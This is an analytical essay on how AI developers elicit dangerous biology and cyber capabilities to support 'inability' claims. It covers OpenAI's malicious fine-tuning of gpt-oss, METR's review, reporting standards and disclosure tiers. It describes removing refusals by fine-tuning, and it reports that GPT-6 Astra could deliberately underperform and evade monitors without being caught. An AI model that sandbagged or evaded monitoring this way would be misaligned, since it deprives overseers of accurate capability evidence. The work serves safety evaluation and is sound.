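| Virology troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems | 40% (average) | Above |
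| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that people rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Above the first, below the second |
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix an error in a published protocol | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same with unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a stronger model that it kept on its own servers and had judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues found the fine-tuned model one point better than o3 on tacit knowledge and worse on their other biology tests. In OpenAI's model card, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge too. The difference may be because the paper's results are for a near-final checkpoint and the model card's are for the released model. On four further tests from SecureBio, the fine-tuned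 model did about as well as o3 on average.

### Why ProtocolQA mattered so much

o3 was a useful yardstick, but it was already close to the High threshold in biology. According to METR, it had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, and ProtocolQA was the only exception. A fine-tuned model that roughly matched o3 elsewhere and also passed ProtocolQA would have been hard to keep below High. Much of the biology claim therefore rested on 108 questions about failed experiments.

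ProtocolQA tests an important skill, because a novice who follows a protocol will probably make mistakes, and a model that can't find them is much less useful. The fine-tuned model's shortfall from the 54% baseline is also probably too large to be due to chance. The model scored below the median expert's 42%, and even a score of exactly 42% on 108 questions would have a 95% confidence interval that reaches only about 51%.

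A more serious doubt is that OpenAI blocked the model from browsing websites that could give away the answers, including a large public collection of protocols. This makes sense for measuring how well the model reasons about errors, but a novice could open those websites, so the score may understate how much a model with a browser could help someone following a published protocol. The fine-tuned model also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, which partly answers this doubt because its 52 protocols come from experts' own laboratory work and aren't available online.

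### Training the model for hacking

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges drawn from high school competitions, college competitions and an uncategorised set. The model worked at a command line with standard hacking tools and could browse the web, though the team blocked sites with solutions. The team used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final measurement.

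The training hardly helped. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance, and ended 3 points below o3's. On five simulated networks, four of them easy, every model scored 0% without hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and that neither helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests. Even after training, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

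They also trained the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best. None of the extra methods added more than four points.

Repeated attempts looked more promising. The team fitted a curve to the results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success per attempt and α allows for repeated attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α is 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. OpenAI reports only 16 runs per challenge, so this is probably a long extrapolation and could be well off in either direction.

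The team thought that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. They conceded that a well-resourced attacker could make the attempts offline, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. If each attempt took an hour on one H100 at $4.50, 367 attempts would cost about $1,650, a tiny part of the assumed attacker's budget.

### What METR reviewed and what OpenAI changed

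Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI hacking agents, to criticise the method. METR received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the team had put through malicious fine-tuning. METR didn't assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also limited METR to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

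METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed a version that had overstated performance and reran all the models | Implemented |
| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Plot scores against computing effort | Published plots | Implemented |
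| State the attacker's computing power, skill and data | Described the attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results after anti-refusal training alone | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for High | Described a "holistic process" and explained what ProtocolQA adds | Partly addressed |

OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as incorporated. METR's table adds up to 8, perhaps because METR left out the item it considered only partly addressed. OpenAI did best on elicitation, implementing five of seven recommendations, and worse on additional evaluations, implementing two of six.

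OpenAI counted 22 recommendations across all the reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. It turned down an urgent request to use best-of-n on all the evaluations because it expected little further gain. Another urgent request was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, replying that dropping it would leave a major gap.

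OpenAI's reply is fair, given what the test measures. But o3 had failed ProtocolQA, so keeping that test made it easier to place gpt-oss below High. Outsiders could trust the decision more if OpenAI had published its criteria before it knew the results.

METR raised this again after the paper came out. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so readers can't calculate the safety margin. This matters for the tacit knowledge test, where the fine-tuned model scored above one expert baseline and below another.

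METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it didn't change its conclusions but made one material edit. At OpenAI's request, it removed a mention of differences between the draft and the published paper from its discussion of the criteria for High, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. That may have been OpenAI's only reason, but the deletion concerned the point on which METR was least satisfied, and outsiders can't judge whether the missing sentence mattered.

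### The case against the seven premises

OpenAI's strongest evidence was on refusals. It trained the model not to refuse and confirmed that it never did on ProtocolQA. But another safeguard partly remained, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. An attacker could add such material back. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data hadn't been cut, and found that the two scored similarly on biology after anti-refusal training. This suggests that the cuts had little effect, but the models may differ in other ways. The team acknowledges that further training on the removed documents could still produce gains.

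The evidence on training is also strong, because the team used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which is probably better than most attackers could build. The data was weaker, and the team describes it as fairly small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A state might well have such examples.

The team gave the model only basic tools, a browser and a command line, and acknowledged that more elaborate scaffolds might improve its performance. They cited the research behind Incalmo, the toolkit that let models break into simulated networks where ordinary tools had failed. The 0% result on OpenAI's simulated networks is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do with a similar toolkit.

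The team used the highest reasoning setting throughout. In biology, using extra computation to run the model many times and take the most common answer did not improve scores on the tests they plotted. In hacking, however, their own estimate implies that scores would keep rising well beyond the number of attempts they used for the main results.

The premise about real failures has the least support. In the hacking tests, the model misjudged how long its tools could run, had trouble with parsing, and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues regard these as weaknesses in general agentic ability, which explains why training on hacking challenges didn't fix them. But a better scaffold might fix some, and some would probably count as spurious under METR's 2024 procedure. The team doesn't report correcting these failures and rerunning the tasks, and OpenAI says in the model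 card that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds.

Wallace and colleagues don't discuss sandbagging, but this omission matters less than it would for a model released in late 2026. Training on closely related tasks would probably have removed most deliberate underperformance, and the failures they describe look more like clumsy mistakes than deliberate ones. OpenAI also avoided rewarding or penalizing the model for how its reasoning looked, so the transcripts were more likely to reveal any plan to fail.

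OpenAI's testers had the skill, but they worked for a company that wanted to publish the model. METR criticised the method without trying to get a higher score itself, and SecureBio tested a model that OpenAI had trained. A second team with its own training data and a reward for a higher score would have been a much better check.

The cybersecurity elicitation had obvious gaps, but the model scored below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be well below High. The biology elicitation was more thorough, but the model's margin below High was thinner. o3 was already near that threshold, and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High the month before. Both halves of the claim were probably true for the attacker OpenAI described, using the methods of mid-2025, though the biology half depends more on thresholds that OpenAI hasn't published.

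### What the claim leaves out

METR points out that OpenAI's scope excluded actors with more resources than the assumed attacker, even well-meaning ones. METR's example is a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss and then releases the weights. Someone with a seven-figure budget could then repeat OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning on the start-up's model, which would be a much better starting point. OpenAI's claim doesn't cover improved versions of gpt-oss that other people publish later.

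An attacker may also get help from stronger models as time passes. The method in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) raises the harmful capabilities of other open models by training them on apparently harmless answers from a frontier model. OpenAI used o3 to prepare some of its training data in 2025, but an attacker starting today could use a far stronger model.

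OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the danger from models already available. It compared its fine-tuned model with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model was generally the most capable, but on most biology tests at least one of the others came close. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned those models, so the comparison probably underestimated them and overstated the danger gpt-oss added. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states the conclusion as a belief that the net new harm is "limited".

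This argument can't replace the inability claim. If every open model were already dangerous, a new one could add little and still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that a series of releases could push open models to High in small steps.

### Comparable tests of other open models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports OpenAI's basic approach. It notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove an open model's safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers can fine-tune the model for harm or undo its safety training.

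Researchers have applied the same idea to specialised biology models. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* uses adversarial fine-tuning to study a model of genetic sequences whose developers left viral genomes out of the training data. If fine-tuning can restore the missing ability, leaving out the data doesn't support an inability claim. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise assumes an attacker who fine-tunes on public biological data. It also considers an attacker who reads useful information from the model's internal activity, a method OpenAI didn't report trying on gpt-oss.

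Meta released Muse Glimmer, a general-purpose open-weight model, in August 2026. Its card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. To compare such risk ratings with OpenAI's, readers need to know whether the developer trained the model for harmful tasks before rating it and, if so, with what data and at what cost.

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. OpenAI's hosted models have since passed that level in biology and cybersecurity. A developer that repeats the gpt-oss experiment on a new open model is therefore more likely to find that the inability claim is false, and it has to run the experiment before publishing the weights.

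## Disputes over published reports and what a report must disclose

Outsiders could examine OpenAI's inability claim about gpt-oss closely because OpenAI published its method and METR published a review of it. For most models, outsiders have little more than the developer's system card. Critics have used these cards to argue that developers under-elicit their models, and in a few cases they could point to a much better score. More often, the card has too little detail to show who is right.

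### Weak testing and weak explanation

In June 2025, critics of the latest dangerous capability results from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that the companies had elicited their models badly, so the models could do more than their scores suggested. They also argued that the companies hadn't explained why the scores, many of which looked high, meant that the models were safe. Rerunning the tests with better elicitation could settle the first criticism but not the second, because readers can't interpret a score of 60%, however well elicited, without knowing whether the danger starts at 50% or at 90%.

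The most striking example of weak elicitation came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned, perhaps fairly, that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't explain why. The dispute is mainly about tools and computing effort. METR's score shows that Sonnet 3.6 could do much better under METR's conditions, but not what Sonnet 3.7 would have scored under them.

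The number of attempts was also disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models one attempt at each AI research task, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. Google DeepMind also started with one attempt and reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The model hadn't changed, so this settled the dispute for this test. The higher figure is the relevant one for an inability claim because people who use a model for research can often check which of its attempts worked.

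A related complaint concerned OpenAI's "pro" models, which use extra computing power to reason in parallel. When OpenAI released o3-pro without a system card, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, objected that the company should say so if it had skipped a full assessment. For GPT-5, OpenAI treated the ordinary reasoning model's safety results as strong proxies for the pro version and didn't repeat the tests. That assumption may have been correct, but OpenAI could have checked it by rerunning a few of the most important tests.

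The charge of weak explanation applied to all three companies:

- OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create biological threats, but didn't say what result would have put them over it.
- Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added them and found that the model beat experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is too generous to Gemini on one test, where the experts had taken a harder version.
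- Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no numbers. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three.

One defence of the companies is that current tests don't require a model to remember much or learn as it goes, so a high score may be weak evidence about real attacks. This argument could justify a high threshold, but it doesn't address the criticism that elicitation was weak, and the companies should have made it themselves.

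The critics concluded that reported capabilities were substantially below the models' real ones. They admitted that they had picked their examples, because the public information didn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that large gaps existed, but not how common they were.

### OpenAI's biology tests in 2024

In the earlier dispute over o1-preview, several premises were in doubt at once. OpenAI claimed that the model couldn't meaningfully help a novice make a biological or similar weapon, because that takes laboratory skills a model can't replace. Righetti (2024), in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, examined the three multiple-choice tests behind the claim and reasoned that a test supports such a claim only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice make a weapon and the model clearly fails it.

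| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (errors in protocols) | 74.5% near-final, 81% final | About 79%, with Google |
| Tacit knowledge | 69.1% near-final | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning DNA experiments) | 39.4% near-final | 60%, with specialised software |

On ProtocolQA, the near-final model scored below the experts and the final model scored above them, so the result depended on which version was tested. The same problem arose a few months later in the dispute over o1's checkpoints, but for ProtocolQA OpenAI did report the final model's score.

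Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap between the model and the experts, and the dispute there was over tools. The experts had DNA software, while o1-preview had to answer each question in one go without it. The US AI Safety Institute then tried giving o1-preview and other models such software. Their results improved on a different biology task, but the institute found "no clear effect" on the cloning test, and some models did slightly worse. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the missing software explained the gap. Righetti still thought that a better set-up might exist, since the best methods can take months to find. He also noted that o1-preview scored no better than GPT-4o and worse than an older Claude model, which had reached about 50%. A stronger model doing worse than earlier ones is a reason to suspect the elicitation.

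Four of the five results OpenAI gave for this test were 39.4%, which made Righetti wonder whether something had gone wrong with the measurement. He says the test has 41 questions. No single run on 41 questions can produce 39.4%, but 13 correct answers out of 33 can, so OpenAI may have used a shorter version. OpenAI didn't state the number of questions, so readers have to guess.

He also pointed out that a model's performance alone may be a poor guide to what a person can do with its help. On another set of biology questions, novices raised their scores from 20–30% to 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, whereas GPT-4o seems to have scored close to zero by itself. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring between the two results, so the contrast is only suggestive.

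Finally, OpenAI made no allowance for later improvements in elicitation. Anthropic had made one for Claude 3. The model didn't trigger any of Anthropic's hard tests in this area, but Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months.

OpenAI has since addressed some of these complaints. It replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with open-ended questions, and Reed and colleagues acknowledge that it explained the change very clearly. It also published expert baselines for most of its biology tests of gpt-oss. These changes make later claims easier to check, but they don't show whether o1-preview was below the threshold.

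### Disputes in 2026

The clearest dispute over elicitation in 2026 was METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't hide dangerous goals. METR disputed Anthropic's assumptions about training and sandbagging, but its preliminary results came from an older model, so they didn't establish how well Opus 4.6 could perform after training.

Anthropic checked its dangerous capability tests of Opus 4.6 for refusals and sandbagging. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from the final version of the model, two unfinished versions and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded them for signs such as deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness.

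This is useful to report, but a mixed sample can miss a narrow problem. If there were 50 tests and Anthropic sampled evenly across the tests and the four versions, it would have about five transcripts per version on each test. If only the final version held back, and on only one test, the grader would have about five chances to notice, and the errors might look like genuine mistakes. For an inability claim, it would be better to sample heavily from the few tests that the claim depends on.

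Other disputes concern the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons and points out that the company's policy calls the change a revision while its system card calls it a clarification. Better elicitation can't settle this dispute, but the wording determines what the elicitation has to rule out. Testers who need to show that a model can't replace a leading virologist can accept results that would be alarming if they needed to show that it can't help a competent team.

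### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts in developing it. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of the standard's 28 criteria, three of which concern elicitation.

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
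| Version tested | Whether it was the released version, and whether it had all, some or few of the safeguards | If testers used only other versions, an estimate of how their capability differs from the released one |
| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't try |
| Elicitation methods | Prompting, sampling, tools, scaffolding and any fine-tuning | A detailed description, including training data, prompt design, limits on tokens or time, and sampling settings |

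A report should disclose its fine-tuning dataset and method, because "custom fine-tuning" could mean ten examples or ten thousand. With that information, a biologist can judge whether the examples resemble the dangerous task, and an engineer can judge whether there were enough of them.

Other criteria that help with inability claims require a developer to report the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. The developer must also report results under different conditions, such as with and without a tool, or state that it didn't vary them. To answer the criticism that its explanation is weak, it must state which scores would rule a capability in or out and whether it chose those scores before running the test.

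STREAM grades the report, not the testing, so a developer can get full marks for describing an inadequate test. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example of excellent reporting, six researchers work for eight weeks and the model can use up to 16,384 tokens per answer. That limit could be far too low for some questions, but readers can raise this objection because the report states the limit.

The three elicitation criteria also leave out some of the seven premises. A developer can meet the criteria without saying whether the model was sandbagging, what caused the remaining failures, or whether further effort had stopped helping. A report that supports an inability claim should therefore also state the causes of failure and the gain from the last round of elicitation.

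A more serious limit is that STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't enough for red-teaming or for studies of how much a model helps people, but developers now rely on such work for some of their most important claims. Anthropic, for instance, used an exercise with expert teams to argue that Mythos 5.2 falls short of helping with novel weapons.

### What audit cards add

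An audit card describes the circumstances of the testing, and developers can include one in an ordinary system card. Staufer and colleagues propose that testers report who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers would also state their assumptions and limitations and justify their choices throughout the card.

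The item on access and resources is the most relevant to elicitation. It covers whether the safeguards were on, how much computing power and money the testers had, and how long they worked. Readers need these facts to judge whether a team stopped because the model had reached its limit or because of a launch deadline. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, only seven specified the testers' resources, and none did so comprehensively.

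Audit cards also include obsolescence criteria, which state when a result stops being valid. None of the 20 reports had any. A developer could write, for example, that its inability claim lapses if it opens a fine-tuning service, or if someone publishes a scaffold that raises a similar model's score by more than 10 points. Such criteria would help because elicitation methods keep improving after the tests end, which weakens all inability claims.

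Testers are unlikely to volunteer all this. One of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that resources such as time are hard to track when testing is chaotic. Fuller reporting also takes time away from testing. Staufer and colleagues found that only 2 of the 21 governance frameworks they analysed required or recommended reporting access and resources, so rules put little pressure on testers to report them.

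### Three reports from 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues published a comparison that applied STREAM to three of the most detailed reports of the time, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 applicable criteria, at least one report fully met 8 and partly met another 8. No report met the other 7, including the criterion on elicitation methods. Each report gave some basic information, but not enough to show whether the results were close to the model's real limit.

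The best-documented test in the o3 report met or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. No company did best on every criterion, since Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

The same virology test shows how a reporting choice can hide progress. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio later used its recommended format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI's version missed this improvement, perhaps because the easier format had reached its ceiling. An outside team can therefore show that a developer's test was uninformative even if the outside scores are lower.

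All three people who wrote the comparison, including Righetti, also helped write STREAM, so the comparison isn't an independent check of the standard. They reduced the risk of unfair grading by sending their judgements to the companies and considering any objections. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have followed it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

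### System cards in late 2026

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does well on the items about versions and safeguards. It gives scores with and without refusals counted as correct, along with some helpful-only scores, so readers can work out how much refusals could have lowered a result. Most earlier cards did not give enough information to do this.

Readers also need to know what tools, budget, attempts and training the model had for each failed test. On the test of errors in laboratory protocols, Astra fell 9 points short of OpenAI's threshold even with refusals counted as correct. That margin would be thin if the model had one attempt and no browser, but much more convincing if OpenAI had already given it many attempts, a browser and training on similar protocols.

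OpenAI disclosed more about sandbagging than STREAM's elicitation criteria require. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra sandbagged in its capability tests. But they make a transcript with no signs of sandbagging weaker evidence that Astra was trying to do well.

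The card also has a public change log. On 22 September, almost three weeks after the release, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench because the earlier tests had been misconfigured. HealthBench doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but a similar mistake could affect a test that does. A dated correction is good practice, and for an inability claim the developer should also state whether the new score changes its conclusion.

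Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 raises a different problem, because its inability claim for novel weapons rests partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic under-elicited Mythos 5.1, the error carries over to the claim about Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1 was also a strong model for comparison, and Anthropic reported that it substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Under STREAM, one document should contain everything a reader needs, so a card that relies on an earlier model should repeat how the company tested that model, including the tools and budget.

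Anthropic handled one inability claim about Opus 5 well. The fully trained model refused when tested on running an influence campaign, but Anthropic based its finding on the helpful-only version, which was still "well below" the capability needed to run an operation by itself. Refusals therefore can't explain the result, though poor tools or a small budget still could.

Outside reports can fill some of the gaps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 hacking challenges, compared with Astra's 86. This is good evidence that Astra is more capable than Sol, but it doesn't show what Astra can't do.

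### What developers can reasonably keep back

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A full account of how testers removed refusals or trained a model on dangerous biology could help an attacker do the same. Methods that raise a model's performance are also commercially valuable.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sets out how this industry body would divide the information from biological safety tests:

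| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | Models tested, sample tasks, high-level findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Detailed test methods, full threat models, general descriptions of how testers enhanced the model |
| Private recipients | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

The tier can change with the results, because a method that works well is more dangerous to publish than one that fails. Under this scheme, much of what a reader needs to judge elicitation would never become public.

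The division seems too broad for some of these details. A jailbreak or a set of expert demonstrations would help an attacker directly, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that a model had ten attempts and 5 million tokens, or that four people worked on the test for three weeks. Developers could routinely publish such numbers and withhold the prompts, code and data.

McCaslin and colleagues propose confidential review for the details that are really dangerous. The developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. Under STREAM, the developer then doesn't lose marks for leaving the details out. Reed and colleagues suggest that the reviewer verify that the elicitation followed best practice and say so publicly.

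A reviewer who only confirms receiving the details tells the public almost nothing about their quality. It would be more useful for the reviewer to name the premises they checked, say whether they tried to beat the developer's score, and give the result.

Confidential review also requires readers to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. The reviewer may depend on the developer for access and may need its approval to publish, as METR did in the gpt-oss review. SecureBio follows a published standard for independence, AEF-1, and has released reports on its pre-release tests separately from the developers. A reviewer that is free to publish separately can publicly disagree about whether the elicitation was adequate, even if it can't release the evidence.
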